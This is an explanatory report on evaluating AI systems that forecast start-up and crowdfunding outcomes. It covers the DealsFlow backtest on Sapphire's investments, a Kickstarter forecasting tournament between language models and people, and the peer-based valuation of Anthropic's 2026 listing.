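Pitch decks are optimistic, and language models tend to adopt the framing of their input, so DealsFlow has two safeguards. The first caps a rating for market, financials, traction or differentiation if neither a web page nor the company register supports it. The cap is 78 for an early-stage company, 60 for a later-stage one, and 70 if the deck gives no recognisable stage. Vision and founders are exempt because outsiders can rarely check them.

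The other safeguard is a second review. The same model receives the ratings and the evidence and proposes changes, which it should make only where it can name a specific contradiction or implausibility. The code accepts reductions of up to 20 points per category and ignores any increase. An invented early-stage company shows how the steps combine:

| Category | Weight | First rating | Outside evidence | After cap | Second review proposes | Final rating |
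|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 1 | 80 | exempt | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Market | 1.5 | 85 | yes | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| Financials | 1.5 | 70 | no | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Founders | 2 | 90 | exempt | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Traction | 1.5 | 90 | no | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| Differentiation | 1.5 | 75 | no | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Score | | 82.2 | | 80.2 | | 75.8 |

### Investments too young to have failed

Sapphire exported its records on 8 July 2026. After removing two faulty entries, Tang and Carson had 243 investments made since September 2015, which cost £272.5 million in total. All were made under SEIS or EIS, two British schemes that give people income tax relief on investments in small companies, at 50% for SEIS and 30% for EIS. According to HMRC's *Venture capital schemes*, investors must keep the shares for three years to get the full relief.

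| Years since investment | Investments | Written off | Still valued at cost | Worth more than twice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 73 | 0 | 59 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 28 | 4 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 93 | 28 | 24 | 7 |
| 5 or more | 49 | 15 | 2 | 15 |

Sapphire had written off none of the 73 investments made in the last two years, so a rule that used only the year of investment and favoured recent ones would seem good at avoiding failures. Its AUC was 0.72, meaning that the surviving investment was more recent than the write-off in about 72% of possible pairs. This figure can be reproduced from the table by comparing each of the 47 write-offs with each of the 196 other investments, which gives 9,212 pairs, and counting each pair from the same age group as half right.

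The rule has no skill, because some of those 73 companies will fail later. Their outcomes are right-censored, meaning that the observer records when a company failed or when observation stopped, whichever came first. For a company that received money in January 2025 and was still operating in July 2026, we know only that it lasted at least 18 months. *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2017) describes right-censoring as the most common kind of censoring.

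Any score that happened to be higher for recent companies would falsely appear to work, as the rule did. Tang and Carson therefore based their main results on the 142 investments that were at least three years old, 43 of which were write-offs. Among the 142, the year of investment had an AUC of 0.45, indistinguishable from chance.

Even with the cut-off, the companies had different amounts of time to grow or fail. Tang and Carson used each company's position in July 2026, so an investment from 2016 had ten years and one from early 2023 had little more than three. *Nonparametric Regression Discontinuity Designs with Survival Outcomes* (2026) gives a medical example in which observation of some patients stopped, but never before 28 months. This censoring has no effect on an estimate of survival up to 28 months, but it complicates an estimate of five-year survival. The equivalent of the 28-month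 estimate here would be whether Sapphire wrote off each company within three years of investing.

This matters little for write-offs, which made up about 30% of both older groups. But only 8% of investments aged three to five years were worth more than twice their cost, compared with 31% of those aged five or more. Investors call the pattern the J-curve. Failures tend to come quickly and large returns years later, according to Edison Group's *Edison explains*.

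Another way to handle unresolved cases is to leave them out whatever their age. In *From Ideas to Actions*, Qu (2026) tested an AI system that judges business ideas, using records of 37,569 start-ups in or near the AI industry. Qu counted a company as a success if it had gone public, been acquired or reached a late funding round, and as a failure if it had closed or gone many years without much funding. Qu excluded the other 53% from the scoring. This makes the sample less representative, because the only recent start-ups in it are those that succeeded or closed quickly. Selecting cases by investment date avoids this, because the date is fixed before anyone knows the result.

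### Outcomes that are partly valuations

Tang and Carson's main outcome is the total-value multiple, the money an investment has paid back plus the current value of any remaining shares, divided by the amount invested. The whole portfolio's multiple was 1.53, but only £46 million (11%) of its £417 million total value was money received. The rest was Sapphire's own estimate of what the shares it still held were worth.

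Venture capital funds commonly hold value on paper that they have not yet paid out to investors. The British Business Bank's *UK Venture Capital Financial Returns 2025* (2025) puts the total value of UK funds started between 2002 and 2020 at 1.84 times the money investors had paid in, but those funds had paid out only 0.69 times that money. Funds from 2018 to 2023 had paid out 0.08 times the money paid in.

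Such estimates are hard to check. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA Multi-Firm Review on Private Market Valuation Practices* (2025), which covers a review by the UK's financial regulator, notes that private assets lack the frequent trading that sets prices in public markets. RSM UK's *FCA findings on private market valuation review* lists conflicts of interest among the causes of inappropriate valuations. Sapphire still valued 26 of the 142 older investments at cost, and some of those values may be out of date.

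The estimates could also make the score look better than it is. If Sapphire's staff raise a company's value when they see growth and press coverage, and DealsFlow raises its rating for the same reasons, the estimates and ratings will agree whether or not investors ever get paid. Write-offs are probably a more reliable outcome to test against, since they usually follow a visible failure.

### Comparison with simple baselines

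| Score | ρ with multiple | 95% interval | AUC, avoiding write-offs | AUC, finding investments above twice cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DealsFlow system | 0.45 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Plain model, without cap or second review | 0.38 | 0.24 to 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Regression on sector, stage and cheque size | 0.27 | 0.11 to 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Amount of outside evidence alone | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
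| Size of first cheque alone | 0.03 | −0.13 to 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Year of investment alone | −0.01 | −0.19 to 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.64 |

The full system's ρ of 0.45 is clearly better than chance. The system's average score fell steadily from 77 for investments worth more than twice their cost to 63 for write-offs. But the median score was 65.2 for write-offs and 65.0 for investments that had lost only part of their value, so the score mostly separated the best investments from the rest.

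Identifying the best investments may be more useful than ranking all of them, because ten companies accounted for half of the portfolio's value. The rank correlation ρ ignores how far apart the outcomes are, so the AUC of 0.79 for finding the best investments is more relevant. However, that AUC is based on only 22 successes, and its interval runs from 0.68 to 0.89.

A regression on three facts from the application form (cheque size, stage and sector) reached a ρ of 0.27. Cheque size alone had almost no predictive value, and all 142 companies were at the seed stage when Sapphire invested, so most of the regression's predictive value probably came from the sector. Tang and Carson did not test this. They also trained the regression to predict write-offs but scored it against multiples, which may have lowered its ρ.

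The analysis used the size of Sapphire's first cheque as a predictor because it was known on the day of the decision. Sapphire's total investment in a company would have predicted results much better, but only because it reflects hindsight. Funds put more money into companies that are doing well, and Sapphire's biggest successes received an average of 3.2 rounds of funding from it, compared with 1.4 for companies still valued at cost.

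### The paired bootstrap

The interval for the full system, 0.32 to 0.57, overlaps most of the interval for the plain model, 0.24 to 0.51. A reader might conclude that the gap of 0.07 could easily be chance. But each interval measures how much ρ would vary with a different set of companies, and both systems scored the same companies. Tang and Carson measured the difference directly with a paired bootstrap:

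1. Draw 142 investments at random from the 142, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate ρ for both systems on that same draw.
3. Record the difference between the two values.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If a draw contains many failed companies that both systems rated highly, both correlations fall and the difference hardly changes. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) explains the gain in precision from the formula for the variance of a difference:

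variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The separate intervals imply standard errors of about 0.065 for the full system and 0.070 for the plain model. If the two had scored different companies, the covariance would be zero and the standard error of the difference would be about 0.095. The interval for the difference would then run from −0.12 to 0.26. The paired interval runs from 0.035 to 0.105, which implies a standard error of 0.018 and a correlation of about 0.97 between the two estimates across draws. To get the same precision from separate samples, Tang and Carson would have needed roughly 4,000 investments for each system.

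The estimates move together closely because the systems are nearly the same. On average, the cap lowered the score by 1.2 points and the second review lowered it by another 3.0. Pairing narrows the interval much less when two scores have little in common. The full system led outside evidence alone by 0.235, with a paired interval of 0.037 to 0.429, which is hardly narrower than separate samples would have given.

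Tang and Carson did not run a paired test of DealsFlow against the regression, and they do not claim that the two differ. If pairing narrowed the interval as little there as it did with outside evidence, the interval for the lead of 0.18 would run from about −0.02 to 0.38. So the evidence that DealsFlow beats a regression on three simple facts is weaker than the evidence that it beats its own plain model, even though its lead over the regression is much larger.

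Qu ran such a test using F₀.₅, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of recommended companies that succeeded with the share of successes that the system recommended, giving more weight to the first. On 198 start-ups, Qu's system scored 0.54 (interval 0.41 to 0.66) and a regression on each company's description and industry categories scored 0.32 (0.19 to 0.45). These intervals overlap slightly, but the paired interval for the difference was 0.05 to 0.38. Pairing narrowed that interval very little, and the difference would have been significant without it. Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is significant, because independent errors partly cancel.

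The paired bootstrap resamples companies but not the model's answers. Each version of DealsFlow scored each deck only once, and language models can give different ratings to the same deck on different days. The interval of 0.035 to 0.105 therefore leaves out this source of error, which nobody has measured.

### What the ablation tested

Tang and Carson tested every combination of the two safeguards:

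| ρ with multiple | Without second review | With second review |
|---|---|---|
| Without cap | 0.381 | 0.435 |
| With cap | 0.384 | 0.451 |

The second review raised ρ by 0.054 without the cap and by 0.067 with it. The cap raised ρ by 0.003 without the second review and by 0.016 with it, but the paired interval for the 0.016 gain, −0.006 to 0.040, includes zero. Averaging over the two orders, as a Shapley value does, attributes about 0.06 of the gain to the second review and about 0.01 to the cap. The cap was more useful for finding the best investments. Adding it to the second review raised the AUC for that task by 0.029 (interval 0.011 to 0.051).

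The cap probably did so little for ρ because it lowered the scores of the best investments more than those of the write-offs. On average, it took 1.4 points off investments worth more than twice their cost and 0.6 points off write-offs. Successful companies tended to have high ratings, and only high ratings can reach the cap. The second review lowered the write-offs more, taking off a further 4.2 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the best investments.

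The version with the second review called the model twice and the plain version called it once, so the comparison doesn't prove that limiting the review to lowering scores matters. A review that could also raise scores might have done just as well, and so might the average of two separate ratings.

Recent studies of other tasks show that a second model call should be compared with other ways of using the same number of calls. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, Zhang and Shrestha (2026) had one language model review and correct another's answers to questions in mathematics, coding and other subjects. Having both models answer separately and then picking one answer also took two calls, but was 2.7 to 4.2 percentage points more accurate. In *The More the Better?*, Liu (2026) compared ways of finding errors in credit memos. With two Claude models, asking one reviewer three times and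 keeping everything it flagged at least once did better overall than dividing the checks among three reviewers. Those tasks have definite right answers, unlike rating a start-up, but the same comparison would be easy to run on DealsFlow.

A rough calculation suggests that averaging alone would not explain the whole gain. If two runs of the plain model have a correlation of r with each other, averaging them multiplies their correlation with the outcome by

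√(2 / (1 + r))

If r, the correlation between two ratings of the same deck, were 0.8, averaging them would raise the plain model's correlation with results from 0.38 to 0.40. Reaching 0.45 would require an r of about 0.43, which means the model would have to rate the same deck quite differently each time it read it. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, and Tang and Carson did not measure r. Averaging could still explain part of the gain, and an ordinary second review could explain more of it.

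The ablation removed components of the system but none of the six categories, so it provides no evidence that founders deserve the largest weight or that vision deserves any. This would be easy to test because the system stores the ratings, and code could drop one category and recompute every score in seconds. However, the categories probably overlap, so removing them one at a time could make each look less important than it is.

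### The leakage audit

DealsFlow rewards claims that outside sources support, and successful companies attract more press coverage than failed ones. Tang and Carson did not limit the searches by date, so they checked whether the amount of outside evidence varied with the outcome. For each investment they counted how many of the four categories subject to the cap had outside support.

| Outcome | Investments | Categories with outside evidence |
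|---|---|---|
| Worth more than twice cost | 22 | 64% |
| Worth more than cost, up to twice | 31 | 44% |
| At cost | 27 | 46% |
| Worth less than cost | 19 | 46% |
| Written off | 43 | 38% |

A difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The test correctly treated each company as one case, because a company's four categories are not independent.

Hindsight or real early progress would produce this pattern. A company that already had customers and press coverage when it applied was probably more likely to succeed, and an investor could legitimately have used that information. Age may contribute too, since the oldest companies had the most time to grow and to appear in the news. To separate these explanations, someone would have to count only evidence that existed on the day of the decision, which is hard because date filters on search engines are unreliable.

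The number of categories with outside evidence had a ρ of only 0.22 on its own, so the full score reflects more than that count. Hindsight could still have contributed substantially, because the count records only whether a category had support, while the model read the pages themselves. An article about a large contract signed in 2024, for example, could raise the traction rating much more than a brief mention would.

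The company register is another source of leakage. DealsFlow retrieved each company's current status, which might show that a failed company had dissolved. The second review looks for contradictions between a company's claims and the evidence, and it lowered the scores of write-offs much more than those of successes. That could reflect good judgement, but a reviewer who knew which companies had closed would produce the same result. GPT-6 Luna may also remember some outcomes, because its training cutoff of 18 May 2026 is later than most of them. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025), another study of start-up prediction, used an older model for its main results to reduce this risk.

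Qu could deal with one kind of leakage more directly, by editing the company descriptions to remove phrases that gave away a company's fate. Serious hints appeared in 4.3% of the descriptions tested and were 1.8 times as common for successes as for failures. Removing them lowered the system's score slightly, from 0.66 to 0.63. That is mildly reassuring about obvious hints, but Qu's searches were limited to market conditions around the time of founding, whereas DealsFlow searched for the companies and founders by name.

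The labels in the audit also contain errors. In a separate study of 20 new applications, two analysts checked the labels by hand. They could not confirm 6 of the 48 labels that recorded outside support, and they found support for 7 of the 32 categories that the system had marked as having none.

### Only funded companies

Sapphire's analysts and committee had approved every company in the data. The backtest therefore measures whether DealsFlow can rank companies that people had already chosen, but not whether DealsFlow would have rejected good companies. It also cannot show whether DealsFlow would choose better than Sapphire's analysts, because nobody recorded what happened to the applicants they turned down.

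Researchers call this the selective labels problem. In lending, a bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that testing a model only on those borrowers can be highly misleading about its performance on all applicants. Some lenders try to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites work from 1983 on the same problem in medicine, where researchers had measured the accuracy of some diagnostic tests only in patients sent for a definitive examination.

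Tang and Carson think selection probably made their task harder, since the obviously weak applications were missing. That is plausible for the overall score, but selection can also distort how useful a single category appears. Suppose the committee funds companies with either excellent founders or strong sales. A funded company with weak founders will then usually have strong sales, and may do well because of them. The founders' rating could therefore look useless among funded companies even if it is a good predictor among all applicants.

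Two of the four authors work for Sapphire, including its chief executive, Vasiliki Carson. Sapphire supplied the data, chose the companies, estimated the value of most of them and owns DealsFlow jointly with Queen's University Belfast. In *Advancing AI in investment management* (2026), Carson looks forward to the "commercialisation" of a wider digital platform that Tang is building under the same partnership. The data and code are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. However, the authors disclose these interests and report several results that make their product look less impressive, including the weak effect of the cap and the pattern in the leakage audit.

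They recommend a prospective test on new applications. If Sapphire also followed the companies it rejected, it could learn something about the successes it missed. But at its recent pace of about 36 investments a year, Sapphire would need about seven years to collect another 142 that were at least three years old.

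## Predicting thirty Kickstarter campaigns before they closed

Sapphire would need about seven years to collect another set of start-up investments old enough to judge, whereas the outcome of a Kickstarter campaign is known within weeks. Kickstarter is a crowdfunding site where people set a funding goal and a deadline for a product idea, and backers pledge money, usually in return for the product. If the pledges fall short of the goal, nobody pays. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used thirty live campaigns to compare the predictions of language models with those of managers and investors.

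Prospective tests like this one are still uncommon. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, several papers have claimed that AI systems match the best human forecasters, but those papers used questions that had already resolved, and many report problems with leaked information.

### How the tournament worked

Csaszar and colleagues selected the thirty live technology campaigns in the United States that were due to close soonest. Each needed a goal of at least $10,000 and a launch date after the training cutoff of every model in the test. This fixed rule left little room for choosing convenient cases. GPT-5 then condensed each campaign page into about 500 words, leaving out the product's name, the money pledged so far and the backers' comments. The models and the people judged these summaries between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers deposited the predictions in a public archive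 before they knew the results.

Each of the 19 models compared the thirty campaigns two at a time. It read both summaries, wrote a short analysis and named the campaign it predicted would raise more money. Each model compared every pair twice, once in each order, to offset any bias toward the summary that came first. This made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model. The researchers then ranked the campaigns by their number of wins out of 58.

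Suppose there are only three campaigns. A beats B in both orders, B beats C in both orders, and A and C each win once against each other. A has three wins, B has two and C has one, so the ranking is A, B, C. If C had beaten A both times, all three would have two wins and the method could not rank them. With thirty campaigns, such contradictions tend to average out.

The 346 managers were recruited online. Each compared three pairs, and together they covered the same 870 comparisons. The three investors were current or recent MBA students who had worked in fields such as venture capital, banking and consulting. Each ranked all thirty campaigns from printed summaries, on camera and without AI or a search engine.

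The models could not have memorised the results, but the pledges already made would have revealed much about them. Most of the campaigns were at least half over, and three closed during the three days of forecasting. In *Launch Hard or Go Home!*, Etter, Grossglauser and Thiran (2013) used the money pledged in the first 15% of a campaign's run to predict whether it would reach its goal, with over 85% accuracy. The tournament therefore had to hide the pledges from the models as well as collect forecasts before the campaigns closed. The tournament's researchers checked that Google searches based on the summaries rarely found the campaigns.

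### How firmly the models won

| Forecaster | ρ with money raised | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order (average) | 0.00 | 50% | 19% |

With thirty campaigns, ρ must be at least about 0.31 to be significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Gemini and the best investor scored well above that, while the managers and the weakest investor scored below it.

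Csaszar and colleagues put the best investor's pairwise accuracy at about 60% in their introduction and discussion but at 67% in their results. The higher figure is more plausible, because a ρ of 0.45 usually corresponds to about 65% of pairs in the right order. The universities' publicity used the lower figure, both in Smelser's (2026) *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* and in NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* If the best investor's accuracy was 67%, the best model's lead is 12 percentage points instead of 19.

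The researchers tested the differences with a paired bootstrap, as Tang and Carson did for DealsFlow. Gemini's lead of 0.55 over the managers had a p-value of 0.001. Its lead of 0.29 over the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, which is significant at the 10% level that Csaszar and colleagues use but not at the usual 5%.

Gemini was also the best of 19 models, while the best investor was one of only three, so there were more chances for a lucky high score among the models. Several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result is less likely to come from a single lucky ranking. But apart from the smallest version's, their rankings correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97, so they add much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasters would.

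The managers' low score also needs careful interpretation, because it comes from a ranking that combines the judgements of 346 people, most of whom never saw the same pair. Each campaign appeared in about 69 comparisons, so chance could easily move its share of wins by six percentage points. More judgements per pair might have improved the ranking. The managers also had little financial incentive to think hard. Each judged three pairs, and five people drawn from the most accurate tenth received a bonus, but someone guessing at random has a one in eight chance of getting all three right.

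The best models therefore clearly outperformed the managers' combined ranking and probably outperformed these three investors. The result is much weaker evidence of how the models compare with experienced venture capitalists, who would normally meet the founders and ask questions.

Csaszar and colleagues also warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement makes an AI forecast worse. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave a ρ of 0.67, below Gemini's 0.74. But they knew which model was best only after the campaigns had closed. A company choosing a forecaster beforehand might have picked one of the Claude models, which ranked near the bottom of the models despite high scores on most standard benchmarks. Combining forecasts can be sensible for someone who does not know which forecaster will do best. They also averaged two finished rankings, so the result does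 not show what happens when a person and a model work together.

### Ranking the campaigns and finding the money

The managers ranked the campaigns less accurately than the best investor did, but their five favourites raised far more money than the investor's five because funding was extremely uneven. The least successful campaigns raised $10 each and the most successful raised $481,926. Two of the thirty, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, raised 69% of all the money.

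Csaszar and colleagues measured this with value capture, which is the money raised by a forecaster's top five divided by the money raised by the true top five. The true top five raised $1.17 million. Two invented rankings of the same campaigns show how far this measure can diverge from ρ:

| Ranking | ρ | Value captured |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, except that the best-funded campaign falls to sixth | 0.99 | 62% |
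| True top five in order, the other 25 in reverse | −0.16 | 100% |

Moving the ring from first place to sixth barely lowers ρ, but an investor who buys only the top five would then miss it. Reversing the order of the bottom 25 makes ρ negative without affecting that investor.

The two largest campaigns raised 78% of the true top five's money. A forecaster whose top five included both would therefore capture at least 78%. Including only one would capture between 37% and 66%, and including neither would capture at most 27%. This is why the results fell into two groups, with eleven models and the managers capturing 83% or more and the other forecasters capturing 50% or less.

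So the managers' top five must have included both large campaigns, while the best investor's included only one. The managers' lead of 35 percentage points is smaller than the contribution of either campaign, so one different choice by the investor could have erased it. Someone choosing five campaigns at random would include both only one time in 43, so the managers probably had some ability to recognise popular products. But a single success is weak evidence that they would do it again.

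In their discussion, Csaszar and colleagues contrast the models' 83% with the best human's 50%. They leave out the managers, whose 85% was as good as the results of many of the models.

An investor who can fund only five projects should care more about value captured than about ρ. But value captured depends on very few campaigns. When the bootstrap resamples the thirty campaigns with replacement, the ring is missing from 36% of the samples, and the score in those samples depends mainly on the vacuum cleaner. The measure would be fragile in most samples of this size, because large successes are rare. In Kickstarter's *Stats*, only 23% of technology projects reach their goal, and about 5% both reach it and raise $100,000 or more.

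### A rule based on one fact

Csaszar and colleagues compared the models with people and with random ordering. They also published each campaign's category, so a simple rule can be tested too. Thirteen of the campaigns offered physical products, and the other 17 offered apps, software or websites. The eight that raised the most money all offered physical products. Ranking every physical product above the rest, with ties within each group, gives a ρ of 0.63.

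That is higher than any human score in the tournament and not far below the best models. With random guesses for pairs within the same group, the rule gets about 69% of all pairs right, compared with 67% for the best investor and 79% for Gemini.

This rule also works on the researchers' later sample of 26 campaigns, where its ρ is about 0.58, which eases the suspicion that a rule found after the results are known deserves. Category was also among the most useful predictors in an earlier study, *How to Succeed in Crowdfunding* (Tran, Dontham and colleagues, 2016), which used facts about 151,608 Kickstarter projects and their creators to predict with 76% accuracy whether each project would reach its goal.

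Csaszar and colleagues argue that the models' success reflects more than surface pattern matching. The high values of ρ are not strong evidence for that, since backers prefer gadgets to apps and ranking campaigns by that preference alone would produce much of the correlation. The money captured by the models' choices is better evidence. Choosing five of the 13 physical products at random would capture 42% of the value on average and would include both large campaigns only 13% of the time. Eleven of the 19 models chose both, so they seem to have distinguished between gadgets as well, although models with similar rankings will often succeed together.

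### A second set of campaigns

The researchers preregistered a replication that tested only the models and ran it on campaigns that closed in late November and December 2025. Four of the thirty campaigns disappeared from Kickstarter before scoring, leaving 26, according to the appendix (the main text mentions three disappearances).

The models could still rank the campaigns, though generally less well. Gemini's ρ fell from 0.74 to 0.63, as one would expect if its earlier top score was partly due to luck. High-effort GPT-5 scored 0.69, while GPT-5 Mini fell from 0.71 to 0.49.

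The task was also harder because in 15% of the pairs the two campaigns finished within $100 of each other, compared with 5% in the original sample. Predicting whether a failed app will raise $10 or $40 is mostly guesswork and has no practical value, but getting the order wrong lowers ρ just as any other ranking error does.

The rank correlation between the models' performance in the two samples was about 0.54. With 19 models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.10 to 0.80. Models that did well in one sample therefore tended to do well in the other, but a model's exact rank in either table means little.

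Csaszar and colleagues also ran four of the weaker models ten times each on the new campaigns and added up the wins. Three improved by between 0.02 and 0.07, and Llama 3.1-8b fell from 0.46 to 0.30. The average did not change, probably because repeated runs of a model share most of their errors, so combining them helps as little as averaging correlated peers. If the runs have a correlation of 0.9 with one another, ten give only about as much information as 1.1 independent runs. Llama's fall suggests that its single run scored high by chance. As with DealsFlow, the bootstrap intervals do not include this kind of chance variation.

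### Do better reasoners forecast better?

Csaszar and colleagues tried to explain why some models did better than others by regressing each model's ρ on its scores in three standard tests: Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields), MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) and LiveCodeBench (programming). Each coefficient is the change in ρ for a one-standard-deviation rise in a score.

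| Test | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.084 | 0.154 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.029 | −0.037 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.045 | −0.051 |

Only Humanity's Last Exam was significant, and on its own it explained 32% of the variation in ρ. Csaszar and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, but suggest that being a "deep thinker" appears to drive a model's foresight.

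The data cannot support much of that. The three sets of scores in the paper correlate with one another at 0.73 to 0.89, so the regression has the same problem as the example of two overlapping inputs. The coefficient of 0.154 compares models that differ on Humanity's Last Exam but score the same on the other two tests, and few of the 19 models come close to that. Adding the other two tests nearly doubled this coefficient and turned their own coefficients negative, a common sign of overlap. The negative coefficients are therefore not good evidence that skill in programming makes a model worse at judging campaigns.

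Six companies made all 19 models, and three of the entries are GPT-5 with different amounts of reasoning. The usual standard errors treat the entries as independent, so they probably overstate the precision. All 19 values of ρ also come from the same thirty campaigns. If those campaigns happened to suit GPT-5, whose versions have high scores on Humanity's Last Exam, the regression would overstate how well exam scores predict ρ. Repeating the regression with the results from the second sample would be an easy check.

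### What the wait costs

The tournament had definite results within a month, but the outcome it measured was narrow. Pledges measure how many people want a product now, not whether the company will deliver it or survive. The score also counts pledges that creators never received. One app for checking animal welfare ranked tenth with $13,172 in pledges but received nothing because it missed its $25,000 goal.

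Benhenda (2026) faced the same problem in *YC Bench*, with 196 start-ups that had just joined the accelerator Y Combinator. Start-ups can take seven to ten years to be sold or raise a large funding round, so Benhenda scored predictions after about three months. The score used reported revenue or customers where a company had disclosed them, and Google mentions of its website otherwise. A simple forecast based on earlier Google mentions found 14 of the top 20. Much of that success is probably circular, because only 11 companies had disclosed business results, so the forecast was mostly using old mentions to predict new ones. It is more impressive that the forecast found six of those 11, when random choice would have found about one.

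Small samples are another common drawback. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison of people and language models for having only 30 questions. In the Kickstarter tournament, the p-value of 0.063 implies a standard error of about 0.16 for Gemini's lead over the best investor. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, a new test would need about 70 campaigns if the true lead is 0.29, and about 140 if it is 0.20. A full tournament with 140 campaigns takes 19,460 comparisons per model, though a sample of the pairs would probably be enough.

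A larger test is feasible. For *The Role of Soft Information in Crowdfunding* (2024), researchers paid 1,206 people to rate 936 live Kickstarter campaigns, with five raters per campaign. Adding the ratings to a statistical model made it 9% better at telling funded campaigns from failed ones. The raters saw the actual campaign pages, whereas the people in the tournament saw only summaries written by a language model. The summaries made the comparison fair in one sense, because everyone had the same information, but they may also have removed the pictures and videos that people are good at judging. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge that managers normally work with fuller information.

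Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, propose a way to run many tests after waiting once for outcomes. They chose 150 open questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and recorded what four search services returned for them every two days. Once the outcomes were known, they gave the stored results to language models. Repeating the same searches afterwards, even with date filters, almost gave away the answer for up to 92% of the questions. The stored results avoid that leak and let testers change one component at a time. Switching the search service changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the difference between the best and worst models. A newer model's training data could still include the outcomes, so Tao and colleagues test each model only on questions that opened after its release.

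## Valuing a company with few peers: Anthropic's 2026 listing

A stock market listing can also be a prospective test, because analysts publish valuations before the shares have a market price. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude language models, listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. In the preceding months, a research firm valued the company at $144 billion in its lowest scenario, while some of Anthropic's investors expected $2 trillion or more. But this test has only one outcome, compared with thirty in the Kickstarter tournament, and few companies resemble Anthropic closely enough to help value it.

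### How well peers predicted earlier listings

In an initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Kim and Ritter (1999), in *Valuing IPOs*, tested how well comparable firms predicted the value of 190 American companies that listed in 1992 and 1993. They used up to five peers for each company. In one version they used a mechanical rule to pick recent offerings from the same industry, and in another a research firm that specialised in new listings chose the peers.

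Multiples of past earnings, book value and sales had only modest predictive power, largely because they vary widely among young companies in the same industry. Multiples of forecast earnings were much more accurate. Buyers pay for future profits, and a young company's last annual accounts are often a poor guide to them. Liu and colleagues later found the same advantage for forecasts among established firms. However, the method needs a forecast profit, so it cannot value a company that expects to lose money.

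Underwriters, the banks that sell new shares, combine several valuation methods. Roosenboom (2007) studied French underwriters' reports in *How Do Underwriters Value Initial Public Offerings?* The underwriters used peers' multiples, discounted dividends and discounted cash flows, choosing among these according to the company and the state of the market. They weighted the results to estimate fair value, then deliberately set the preliminary offer price below it. An offer price is therefore a biased benchmark for testing a valuation model. If a bank thinks a share is worth $100 and offers it at $80, a model that also gives $100 will appear to be 25% too high.

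### Three peers for Anthropic

In August, Cloudflare, Palantir and SpaceX were among the companies being considered as reference points for Anthropic's valuation, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. Cloudflare sells internet infrastructure, Palantir sells data software, and SpaceX launches rockets and develops AI. SpaceX and Cloudflare traded at 41.6 times expected 2026 revenue, and Palantir at 53 times.

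Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). In *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (2026), the investment adviser Cape Fear Advisors puts third-quarter revenue at about $16.9 billion. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be about $50 billion. Multiplying that by 44.8, the harmonic mean of the three multiples, would value Anthropic at $2.2 trillion, about twice its market value in late November.

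The small number of peers is probably not the main reason for the difference. By the error formula for k peers, three equally suitable firms give an error only 15% larger than an unlimited number would. But these three differ from Anthropic in ways that could bias the result. For example, a dollar of revenue adds more to a company's value if the company keeps more of it as profit, and *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that computing costs took 48% of Anthropic's revenue even after a steep fall. Share prices had also changed since August.

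The multiple itself depends heavily on which revenue the valuer uses. At a value of $2 trillion, the figure that investors were discussing in the summer, the possibilities are:

| Revenue measure | Revenue | Value as a multiple of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, the last full year | $4.6 billion | 435 |
| 2026, if the fourth quarter matches the third | $50 billion | 40 |
| Annual rate expected at the end of 2026 | $100–120 billion | 17–20 |
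| Forecast for 2028 | $190–200 billion | about 10 |

An annual rate, or run rate, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Research & Development World compared Anthropic with earlier listings such as Uber's, using Anthropic's expected year-end run rate but the other companies' revenue for their last completed year. It discloses the mismatch, which makes Anthropic look much cheaper relative to the others. Using the last completed year for every company would be consistent but would ignore a roughly elevenfold rise in Anthropic's revenue since 2025. Forecasts for the same future year would be the fairest basis but the hardest to check.

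### Valuations before the listing

The $2 trillion figure came from several of Anthropic's existing shareholders, who told the Financial Times in August that they expected a listing at that value or higher (Gerut, 2026). This was more than double the company's $965 billion valuation in its last private funding round. The Next Web notes in *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO is priced below what AI stocks already fetch* that Anthropic itself had not given the figure.

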